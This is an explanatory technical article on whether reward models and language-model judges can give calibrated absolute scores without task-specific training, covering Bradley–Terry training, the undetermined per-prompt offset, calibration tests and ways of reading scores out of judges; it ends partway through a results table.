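# Calibrated fine-grained scores from reward models and AI judges without task-specific training

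## Reward models, judges and what a calibrated score would be

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a measure of how good the answer is. Reward models came into wide use with chatbots. Developers cannot have people read every answer a language model produces in training, so they have people judge a sample and fit a reward model to those judgments. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Reward models and ordinary language models prompted to act as judges are now also used to filter training data, pick the best of several drafts and mark student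 work.

Most reward models learn from records of which of two answers a person preferred. Many newer uses instead need a score on a stated scale, such as 1 to 10, that means the same thing across answers and tasks. It is not obvious that a model can learn to give such scores from comparisons, or from general training of any kind.

### Kinds of reward model and judge

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, which are made by having an annotator read a prompt and two answers and mark the better one. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), early collections of such pairs served single tasks, such as summarization, while newer reward models aim at a general notion of goodness across many tasks. General preference data here means pairs of answers to varied prompts, none collected for the task the model will later score. Annotators often also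 rate each answer, for example from 1 to 5, but Lambert notes that the common practice is to keep only which answer was preferred. Meta used the size of the rating gap in training for Llama 2, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

A scalar reward model reads a prompt with one answer and outputs one number. It consists of a language model and a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two scores. The score has no unit and no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls such a model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". Two related types of model are trained on labels for single answers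 instead of pairs. Outcome reward models estimate the probability that a solution ends in the correct result, and process reward models score each step of the reasoning.

A generative reward model writes an assessment, and a program extracts the score from the text. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained one that writes principles for judging the case at hand, then a critique, then a whole number from 1 to 10 for each answer. A scalar model would return the same number on every run, but this model's text varies, so they could run it several times and add up the scores. Eight runs give totals between 8 and 80, a much finer scale than the original ten steps.

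One option that needs no training is to prompt an off-the-shelf language model with instructions for judging. With a typical prompt, reproduced in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), the model gives a brief justification and then a score from 1 to 10. Sources classify these methods differently. *RightDiff* (2026) treats prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models as separate families, whereas Lambert discusses prompted judges and generative reward models under one heading. "Judge" is most useful as a broad term for any language model asked to rate or compare answers, with or without special training.

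| Kind | Takes in | Gives out | Usually learns judging from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | a prompt and one answer | one number without fixed bounds | preference pairs, sometimes ratings |
| Outcome reward model | a prompt and one solution | a probability of a correct result | correct/incorrect labels |
| Process reward model | a prompt and reasoning split into steps | a score for each step | labels on steps |
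| Generative reward model | a prompt and one or more answers | a written assessment with scores or a verdict | preference pairs or ratings |
| Prompted judge | instructions, a prompt and one or more answers | a score or verdict, often with reasons | nothing beyond the model's general training |

Judges also differ in how many answers they consider at once. A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one, so it can't evaluate an answer on its own. A pointwise judge gives each answer its own score, but it may still take other answers into account. DeepSeek's model, for example, can read all the answers to a prompt together before scoring each one, so a 7 given among weak answers may not indicate the same quality as a 7 given among strong ones.

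### Uses that need more than a ranking

Some tasks need only a ranking. In best-of-n selection, a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Landesberg (2026) points out in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that only the order of the answers within that prompt matters. A judge that scores every answer 20 points too high still picks the same answer.

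A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can find the best of several drafts, but its scores don't show whether that draft is good enough to use. This matters when a system may decline to answer, as when a customer-service bot should pass a query to a human if none of its drafts is good enough. On a hard query, even the best draft may be bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the rate of accepting bad drafts more than doubled as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 32. They let annotators reject all the answers on offer, so that a positive score means an answer is better than rejection. Applying a threshold to these scores cut the failures by 70 percent. But zero marks what people will accept for a particular prompt, and people accept more from a poem than from a factual answer, so scores for different prompts still aren't on the same scale.

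A single threshold for all queries requires scores that are comparable between queries. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such scores by training a reward model on levels of user satisfaction instead of preference pairs. They inferred these levels from what chatbot users wrote next. Across different queries, their model separated welcome answers from unwelcome ones better than several models trained on pairs. However, the test cases came from the same chat logs as the training data and were labelled in much the same way, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

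Grading is the clearest case of a task that needs an absolute score, since a student receives a mark rather than a rank. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models, since superseded, on marking 224 real high-school mathematics answers with a reference solution and a rubric. None matched the expert's mark on more than 38 percent of the answers, and even the best was off by two marks or more on 26 percent. On a sample of 50 answers, a second human marker matched the first on 82 percent and never differed by two marks or more.

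Filtering a training set also requires scores that are comparable across prompts, because the pool contains answers to different prompts. Adding the same constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change the ranking within that prompt, but it can cause the filter to keep those answers over better answers to other prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched versions of a small reward model that differed in whether the training target included each prompt's average rating. The version without it ranked answers within a prompt slightly better (76.1 against 75.3 percent of pairs correct). But when each version selected the top 30 percent of a mixed pool, that version's selection was worse by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all five pairs of training runs.

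Training with partial credit requires less of a judge's scores. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored each answer on five to ten weighted criteria. The training method samples 32 answers to a question and reinforces each one according to how far its score lies above the average of the others. If all 32 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, which is what happens under pass/fail marking when every attempt fails. The sizes of the gaps between scores therefore matter as well as their order, but a uniformly harsh judge does no harm because comparing the answers cancels the offset. Partial credit sometimes works worse than rewarding only fully correct outputs. In experiments with two constraints, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that all-or-nothing rewards taught both constraints faster than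 half marks in some cases, but failed in others where half marks worked.

### Order, resolution and calibration

These uses rely on three different properties of a score, which an outdoor thermometer can illustrate. Its readings are in the correct order if it never reads lower on a warmer day than on a colder one. Its resolution is the smallest temperature difference it can show. It is calibrated if the actual temperature averages 20 degrees on the days when the thermometer reads 20, and likewise for other readings.

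A thermometer can have any one of these properties without the other two. If its marks are ten degrees apart and all printed five degrees too high, it has only order. A digital thermometer with a broken sensor may show two decimals and a different reading every day, which gives it high resolution, but the readings are unrelated to the temperature. A thermometer stuck at the town's yearly average of, say, 11 degrees is calibrated, because the average temperature on the days when it reads 11 is indeed 11. But it reads 11 on warm and cold days alike, so it is useless, and calibration is worth having only together with order and resolution.

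With judges too, correcting the scale of the scores can leave their order unchanged. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 ways of mapping the scores of four judges on five datasets onto human ratings. Fourteen improved significantly on the raw scores. The median rank correlation with human ratings, which measures only order, was 0.494 both before and after the mapping. Most of the methods are monotonic, so they cannot reorder the scores.

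In a smaller example from software, *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that a judge and a human rater both preferred cleaned-up code to raw decompiler output. Their ratings correlated at 0.77, but the judge rated the gap between the two versions 2.8 times as large as the human did, a disagreement the correlation alone would not have shown. With one rater and 20 pairs, we can't tell which of them was off.

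It is also common for scores to rank answers well but be too coarse to separate many of them. The judge in Landesberg's main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5, could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and two thirds of the pairs he compared ended in a tie. When he showed the same model tied answers side by side, it picked the better one 78.5 percent of the time, so it could detect differences that its scores did not show.

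The opposite fault is giving different scores to answers of equal quality. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), human assessors compared answers that a judge had scored on a ten-point scale. When the scores differed by less than two points, the humans preferred the higher-scored answer in 11 of 22 cases, no better than chance. When the scores differed by four points or more, they preferred it in all 29 cases.

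The nearest real counterpart to the stuck thermometer is in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026). A correction fitted on one collection of conversations brought the score distributions of different judges three to ten times closer together on another, in which people talked to AI voice systems. Most of the judges were nevertheless no better at picking the more successful conversation than a rule that looked only at its length. They had come to share a scale on which they could not place anything. (Agreement among judges is also less than agreement with people, so this is not calibration in the full sense.)

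### How much training counts as none

"Without task-specific training" can mean several things, and results that look contradictory often come from models with different amounts of help. It is best to think of a ladder:

1. **Comparisons from other tasks only.** The model has learned from general preference pairs and has never seen a rating. Many popular open reward models, such as the Skywork series, are of this type.
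2. **General data that also carries ratings.** The model has seen scores on some scale, but not for the task in question. WildReward, with its four levels of satisfaction, belongs here.
3. **A few scored examples from the target task.** Typically the judge itself stays as it is, and a small anchor set of human-scored answers serves to fit its scores to the human scale. One can also put the examples in the prompt.
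4. **Full training on the target task,** with hundreds or thousands of human scores.

The first two rungs are zero-shot, meaning the model has not been trained on the task or given scored examples from it. Off-the-shelf judges are harder to classify because their developers seldom disclose what they were trained on. The web is full of star ratings and marked essays, so it is prudent to assume that their training data included ratings of some kind.

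Whether a model counts as zero-shot also depends on the task. ArmoRM, an open reward model that learned from ratings, is zero-shot for school essays but not for HelpSteer, a public set of helpfulness ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list among its training data. Examples from the target task don't always come with human ratings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes placing a scored example in the judge's prompt to steady its scale, but the score comes from the model itself. *GRAM* (2025) describes a general reward model that, after training on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, did about as well as a model trained on 92,000. The comparisons taught it to rank summaries but did not set a scale for its scores.

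Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 22 language models score school essays from 1 to 6. They measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and penalises large errors most. The best open model reached 0.604 zero-shot. With 100 human-scored essays to fit the scale, a combination of three models' scores and essay length reached 0.758. For comparison, they cite 0.78 to 0.80 for models fully trained on the same collection and 0.745 for agreement between two human raters. Calibration explains only part of the gain from the 100 essays, because essay length adds new information and is a strong predictor by itself.

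A judge's scores are calibrated on an unseen task if they predict the scores human raters would give. To test this, one can collect the answers that the judge scored 7 out of 10, have people rate them on the same scale without seeing the judge's scores, and check whether their ratings average about 7. One then repeats this for the other scores and for other tasks. The test requires people to agree with each other well enough to provide a target, which is why *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends calibration only where annotators agree.

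To test whether the models in the essay study are calibrated, we would take the essays they marked 4, for example, and check whether the average human score is also 4. Essays that human raters scored 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and those scored 1 received 2.15, but these averages group the essays by human score instead of model score. They don't establish that the models are miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some of this pattern if it kept its scores near the middle when unsure which essays were excellent.

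## What preference training leaves undetermined in a reward score

The models in the essay study were given a scale from 1 to 6. A scalar reward model trained on preference pairs starts without a scale. Its training constrains only part of what its output could mean, and the training formula shows which part.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the same prompt, and 75 of them prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a positive strength and sets A's chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths. Strengths of 3 and 1 fit these votes, since 3/(3 + 1) is 75 percent. A neural network's output may be negative, so reward modelling writes each strength as the exponential of a reward r, which can take any value. For a prompt x,

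P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero becomes 50 percent.

Training looks for network weights that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising, over all pairs, the sum of

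loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when both answers in a pair have equal rewards. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's reward models with a slightly modified version of this loss, on about 1.4 million of the company's own comparisons and a selection of public ones.

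### The missing zero

Now take a trained reward model and add a constant c(x) to every reward it gives under prompt x. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. In any comparison it appears twice and cancels:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the old model from the new one, because both predict them equally well.

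For example, one model might give two poems rewards of 3 and 1, and two answers to a tax question −2 and −4. It then predicts that 88 percent of people will prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. Another model gives the poems the same rewards but the tax answers 8 and 6. The first model scores both poems above both tax answers and the second scores them below, yet both models fit the preference data equally well. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would distinguish the two models, but it is odd to ask an annotator whether a poem is better than tax advice.

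Preference data can also leave the relative scores of answers to the same prompt undetermined. If annotators compare answer A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the data don't determine how one pair should score relative to the other. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers, a format the company preferred because it gave the widest variety of prompts. Such a dataset contains information only about the score gap between the two answers to each prompt.

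The undetermined offset c(x) did little harm in reinforcement learning, which developers built reward models for. It shifts the reward of every answer to prompt x by the same amount, so the best answers remain the best. The offset matters only for thresholds and filters that apply across many prompts.

### What a gap measures

The gap between two rewards under one prompt does have a meaning. Solving the formula for this gap gives the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A.

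| Share preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

So a gap measures how reliably people agree on which answer is better, which need not match how much better it is. If 99 of 100 readers prefer a letter to the same letter with a glaring typo in the first line, the gap is 4.6. If only 60 of 100 prefer sound legal advice to advice that rests on a serious mistake, because many readers miss the mistake and some dispute that it is one, the gap is 0.41, about one eleventh of the gap for the typo.

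People usually agree more about which of two answers is better when the difference in quality is larger, so the gap between the answers' reward scores is of some use as a measure of that difference. Touvron and colleagues had annotators say how much better the chosen answer was. When the annotators called it significantly better, the helpfulness reward model picked the same answer in 80.7 percent of pairs. When they called the difference negligible or were unsure, it did so in 54.7 percent, little better than chance. The annotators also agreed more often on the more distinct pairs.

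Meta modified the loss to use these verdicts, subtracting a margin from the gap before applying the logistic function. The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so the model must separate those pairs by more. This puts some information about the size of the difference into the gap, and it also means the gap is no longer simply the log-odds. But c(x) still cancels, because the margin applies to a difference of rewards.

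The gap between two reward scores doesn't show whether readers disagree with each other or each find the choice close. If three quarters of readers always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, the reward model should learn a gap of 1.10. It should learn the same gap if every reader picks A three times out of four. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that gaps add up. If 75 percent prefer A to B and 75 percent prefer B to C, the gap between A and C must be 2.20, which means 90 percent must prefer A to C. People's actual preferences may not fit this pattern, particularly if they like A and C for different reasons.

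### Gaps without limit

All this assumes that training finds the score gap that matches the votes. But most preference datasets contain only one or a few votes per pair. With a single vote, the observed preference is always 100 percent, which only an infinite gap can match.

Suppose the network ranks every training pair correctly, so the labels are perfectly separable. Doubling all the rewards then doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, for example from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gaps grow but never reaches zero, so no finite set of rewards minimizes it. But if 100 votes on a pair split 75 to 25, the 25 dissenting votes add a high loss when the gap is very large, so the total loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10.

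In practice, several things limit how far the reward gaps grow. Similar pairs with contradictory labels partly make up for the missing votes. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training, also holds the rewards down. Training also ends at some point. Meta's team went through the data only once because longer training could lead to over-fitting. The size of a gap therefore partly reflects the training schedule, so a gap of 3 may predict different levels of agreement in two reward models, even if both learned from the same comparisons.

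### Whether a shared network supplies a common zero

The argument about c(x) shows that comparisons alone do not fix a common zero. A good objection is that a reward model does not have a separate free parameter for each prompt. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same weights for all prompts. If training gives a negative weight to a feature that indicates rudeness, that feature lowers the scores of rude answers on every prompt.

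To add an arbitrary constant to the rewards for each prompt, a reward model would need features that depend on the prompt but not on the answer. These features cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the loss does not train the network to develop them, and weight decay tends to shrink any weight they have. This is a reason to expect a real model's rewards to be roughly comparable across prompts.

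This is plausible, but a common zero may not mark the same quality on every prompt. Suppose annotators tend to prefer the longer of two answers, and the model learns a positive weight for length. A perfect answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" will then score below a mediocre essay. Regularisation can cause a similar problem. A penalty on the square of each reward selects one of the many solutions that fit the data, but for reasons unrelated to quality. The penalty for a given gap between two answers is smallest when one scores above zero and the other equally far below it, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of dreadful ones would both average zero.

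There is little direct evidence of how much the constants vary between prompts, but the small loss in the *Poolwise* experiment from leaving out each prompt's average rating hints that they do not vary much. Zhang and colleagues studied a related question by training a small model with two outputs on the same features, one learning from comparisons and the other from human ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. They then tested it in two ways on prompts from a different collection, using a larger reward model in place of human judgment. Two earlier designs that learned only from comparisons each failed one of the tests. With one of these designs, choosing from more candidate answers led to worse choices. The jointly trained model improved on both tests, even when only its comparison-trained output supplied the score.

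So through shared features, what a model learns from ratings can influence a score that it learns from comparisons. But one test selected the best of several answers to the same prompt, and the other was reinforcement learning. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not affect either test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores had the same zero point across prompts.

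The same paper includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the average predicted attribute rating is at least a constant times the comparison-trained reward, minus an error term. A high reward would then guarantee a minimum absolute quality, but the guarantee weakens as the error term grows. The theorem assumes bounded features, and with bounded features an inequality of this form holds for any two such scores if the error term is large enough. The theorem also applies only to the ratings the model predicts, not to the ratings people give.

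### The Llama 2 rating check

Touvron and colleagues at Meta ran an early test of whether rewards trained on comparisons work as absolute scores. They collected prompts for helpfulness and safety and had three annotators rate the quality of answers from 1 to 7. The average reward rose with the human rating. The researchers called the reward models "well calibrated" with human preferences and concluded that the reward could serve as a score for single answers, despite its pairwise training.

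The result is encouraging, but calibration requires scores to match the ratings, not just rise with them. Averaging over many prompts can also hide offsets that differ between prompts. Suppose each prompt has some good and some bad answers, and we add a large random constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, using a different constant for each prompt. If we then average the rewards of all answers that people rated 2, and do the same for those rated 6, the constants largely cancel. The average reward still rises with the rating, but a single answer's reward is now almost useless for comparisons across prompts. A better test would measure how widely rewards vary among answers with the same rating.

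How far the result extends to new tasks depends on how close the test prompts were to the training data. Touvron and colleagues describe the check in a single paragraph and don't say where the prompts came from, but the circumstances suggest that they were close. Meta built the reward models to score one family of chatbots. Annotators supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning they compared answers from the latest version of the chatbot, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those in its training data. The check was therefore hardly zero-shot, since the models had been trained on a great many comparisons of much the same kind of text, though not on any ratings from 1 to 7.

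The human ratings were probably noisy too, since chance-corrected agreement between raters in Meta's 7-point helpfulness evaluations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Meta thought the reward might be biased towards Llama 2's answers, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge for the final comparison with ChatGPT. Llama 2 still won under GPT-4, but by a smaller margin.

### Ratings of open-ended answers

A later study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), used more ratings per answer and reward models from several developers. The researchers took 50 open-ended requests from chatbot logs, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan, and chose 15 varied answers to each from a large set of language models. Twenty-five people rated the overall quality of each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each answer's average rating with its scores from six reward models that ranked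 near the top of RewardBench, a public test of picking the better of two answers.

They report rank correlations in their tables but call them Pearson correlations in the text. A value of 1 means that ranking the answers by reward or by rating gives the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Reward model | All 750 answers | Without the most extreme ratings (598 answers) |
|---|---|---|
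| Tülu 3 8B | 0.462 | 0.351 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.399 | 0.266 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 0.386 | 0.239 |
| QRM 27B | 0.332 | 0.204 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.318 | 0.206 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.084 | 0.009 |

The mean correlation over all answers was 0.330. Jiang and colleagues also scored each answer by how probable its text was under an ordinary language model that had not been trained to judge answers. Over 56 such models, the mean correlation was 0.361. On these prompts, a reward model from near the top of the rankings therefore correlated with human ratings no better, on average, than a measure of how predictable the wording was.

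Every correlation fell when the researchers kept only answers of more similar quality (right-hand column). They suggest that reward models learn mainly from pairs with a clear difference, and so have trouble comparing answers that are about equally good. Meta's accuracy figures fit this explanation. But some fall is inevitable. When the human averages barely differ, there is little to predict, and random variation among the 25 raters makes up more of the remaining difference. Similarly, height predicts weight quite well among adults in general, but hardly at all among adults between 170 and 172 centimetres tall.

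They also selected similar answers in two ways, and the comparison bears on the missing zero. Selecting the most similar 40 percent from the whole pool reduced the mean correlation for reward models from 0.330 to between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the method. Selecting the most similar 40 percent under each prompt left it between 0.28 and 0.33. In the second selection, the six or so answers to each prompt have nearly equal ratings, so most of the remaining differences are between prompts. The rewards evidently still followed these differences to some extent, which they could not have done if each prompt's constant were arbitrary. This supports the objection about shared parameters, but the analysis covers only 50 prompts, and the correlation is too low to set a threshold for single answers.

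The study also covers answers on which people disagreed, but the result depends on how disagreement is measured. With entropy, which is highest when ratings are spread evenly over the scale, the mean correlation was 0.292 for the 120 most disputed answers, 0.175 for the top 60 and −0.073 for the top 30. With the share of raters who departed from the most common rating, it showed no such fall, at 0.363, 0.322 and 0.378 for the same group sizes. A correlation from 30 answers can easily be off by 0.2 by chance. An answer whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 also has an average of 3, so the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages, and the problem of the narrow range applies here too. Jiang and colleagues regard the effect as consistent across measures, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

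Whatever the correlations show, a reward model trained on preferences should in theory have trouble distinguishing disputed answers from mediocre ones. Suppose half the raters score one joke 5 and the other half score it 1, while everyone scores a second joke 3. Each joke would win half of its comparisons with the other, so a Bradley–Terry model should give them the same reward. A developer cannot tell from that number whether users will be split or lukewarm.

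Training does determine reward gaps, but most of the reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested still predicted people's preferences between two answers poorly. The study had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, on five steps from much better to much worse, and correlated these preferences with the reward gaps. The correlation was 0.404 for the Tülu model, but only 0.172 for the older Skywork model and 0.054 for QRM. Probabilities from ordinary language models gave correlations between 0.31 and 0.46. Part of the explanation may be that a gap removes whatever the rewards had captured about differences between prompts. The formula's interpretation of a gap also assumes that the model has learned people's preferences, and most of the reward models had not learned them well on these open-ended requests.

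### Reading a single raw reward

If a reward model scores an answer 2.3, we can't tell whether the answer is good without another score to compare it with. If a reference answer to the same prompt scores 1.2, the gap of 1.1 corresponds to a prediction that about 75 percent of people would prefer the new answer. That prediction may be wrong, but we can test it. Subtracting the average reward of several other answers to the prompt also removes the unknown constant, but the result depends on those answers and is higher when they are poor.

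Software sometimes passes a single reward through the logistic function, which turns 2.3 into 0.91. This is the predicted probability that the answer beats one with a reward of exactly zero, not the probability that it is good. Ordinary preference training does not determine how good an answer with zero reward would be. Rho and Lee's model is an exception, since its zero marks the point of rejection.

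Meta did use a single reward in this way. During reinforcement learning, if the safety model scored an answer below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, that score replaced the helpfulness score. Touvron and colleagues report that on the company's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55 percent of the unsafe answers (a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55). A raw reward can evidently support a useful threshold on familiar material. But Meta's annotators had also labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and the team could tell what 0.15 meant by checking the threshold against those labels.

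## Getting a number out of a language-model judge

A scalar reward model outputs a number, but a language-model judge writes text, one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a number). Before writing each token, the judge computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the next token is the score, "7" has one probability and "8" has another. Software can therefore read these probabilities as well as the digit the judge writes.

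### Five read-outs

The simplest read-out is the written digit. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the score is

s = the score k with the highest probability p(k).

The software can also draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same answer may score 7 on one run and 8 on the next. Every judge can write a digit, including commercial models that return only text. The score takes one token if the judge writes nothing else, and perhaps a few hundred if it writes an assessment first.

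The expected score averages all the allowed scores, weighted by their probabilities:

E = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k).

The division is needed because some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as the word "Score". If 10 percent goes to such tokens and the rest to "8", leaving out the division gives 7.2 instead of 8. The expected score also takes one token, but it requires access to the probabilities. Some commercial services return these for only the 20 most probable tokens, which covers a scale from 1 to 10 but can leave out part of a scale from 1 to 100.

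A third option is to ask whether the answer is good and read the probability of "yes":

Y = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where each term adds up the different spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of this number, since it records only which side of one half the probability falls on. Access and cost are the same as for the expected score.

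Without access to probabilities, one can run the judge n times with random sampling and take the mean:

M = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

This takes n times as much computation as a single score. If the judge writes its score immediately and the software samples from the unaltered probabilities, M approaches E as n grows. If the judge writes an assessment first, the two can differ, because M averages over many assessments while E reflects only the uncertainty left after a single assessment.

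The last read-out, a linear probe, bypasses the output altogether. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe takes the activations z at the point where the score would come next and computes

P = σ(w · z + b),

a weighted sum passed through the logistic function. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled answers, while the judge itself stays unchanged. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the model, but the software needs access to its internals, which in practice means an open model.

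The other four read-outs use the judge without further training. The probe does need training, and its place on the ladder depends on its labels. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from a general preference collection and labelled each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad. Such a probe is on the lowest rung because it has learned only from comparisons on other tasks. A probe trained on human-scored essays and then used to mark essays would be on one of the top two rungs, depending on how many essays it had learned from.

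| Read-out | Access needed | Cost per answer | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written digit | text | one run | none |
| Expected score | token probabilities | one run | none |
| Probability of "yes" | token probabilities | one run | none |
| Mean of n samples | text | n runs | none |
| Linear probe | internal activations | one run, plus training | good/bad labels, or scores |

### What the most likely score leaves out

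Suppose a judge gives two answers these probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.3 |

The expected score for A is 7 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.70 + 9 × 0.10 = 7.9, and the same calculation gives 8.3 for B, so one run of the judge on each answer is enough to separate them. Greedy decoding gives both answers an 8. If we draw one score at random for each answer, B scores higher 43.5 percent of the time, A scores higher 10 percent of the time, and the rest are ties. Even if we average eight draws for each, A still ties or beats B about one time in ten.

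Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove this observation formally in *TrustJudge*. If a judge assigns scores of 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one answer, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the most likely score is 8 for both, but the expected scores are 8.1 and 8.4. When only these two scores are possible, the expected score changes whenever the probabilities do, while the most likely score remains 8 as long as the probability of a 9 is below one half. Taking the most likely score can therefore discard a difference that the expected score keeps.

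The theorem is correct, but it covers only distributions over the same two scores. In general the expected score discards information too, since a judge that is certain of 8 and a judge that is evenly split between 7 and 9 both give 8.0. The theorem also concerns only the judge's probabilities, so whether an answer at 8.4 is really better than one at 8.1 has to be tested by experiment.

The experiment in *TrustJudge* checks each judge against itself. The judge scores two answers separately, then sees them together and says which is better. A conflict occurs when the scores and the verdict disagree, including when the scores are equal but the verdict favours one answer. These are the percentages of conflicts in 10,800 pairs:

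| Judge | Written digit | Plain expected score | TrustJudge method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

TrustJudge computes an expected score with two refinements. It has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and it normalizes the probabilities of the scores so that they add up to one. Most of the improvement comes from using the expected score, even without these refinements.

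Part of the improvement is also built into the measure. Equal scores count as a conflict whenever the verdict isn't a tie, so a read-out that seldom produces equal scores has an advantage. Tossing a coin to break ties would remove about half of these conflicts without any new information. Agreement with reference scores that people had checked improved much less. On the scale from 1 to 5, the TrustJudge score was closer to the reference than the written digit in between 45 and 57 percent of cases, depending on the judge. (If the references were whole numbers, this comparison favours the digit, which can hit them exactly.)

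### Measured gains from each read-out

Girrbach and colleagues first measured how well the written digit works. They took 5,000 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, from the Tülu preference mixture, a public training collection. Twelve judges, three of them trained specifically to judge, scored every answer ten times with random sampling, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

The scores varied a lot between runs. Even for the most consistent judges, the largest versions of Qwen2.5 and Selene, a single score matched the most frequent score for that answer only 70 to 80 percent of the time. For Llama 8B and Prometheus, a small specialised judge, the match rate was 40 to 50 percent. The scores were also high. Some of the strongest judges gave even rejected answers an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10.

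The researchers then compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences. Strict accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the preferred answer scores higher, while lenient accuracy also accepts ties. On the scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B had a strict accuracy of 50.1 percent and a lenient accuracy of 92.6 percent, which means it ranked 7.4 percent of pairs the wrong way round and tied 42.5 percent. On the scale from 1 to 10, strict accuracy rose to 61.2 percent and lenient accuracy fell to 88.3 percent, so the finer scale broke some ties correctly and others incorrectly.

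Girrbach and colleagues tested the alternatives on ten collections of answer pairs and seven collections of rated answers. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the average percentage of pairs ordered correctly, with ties in the written digits broken at random. The second is the average correlation with the reference ratings, some from people and some from GPT-4.

| Judge | Written digit, 1–10 | Expected score, 0–10 | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
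|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 / 0.59 | 80 / 0.59 | 76 / 0.52 | 80 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 / 0.61 | 80 / 0.60 | 75 / 0.53 | – |
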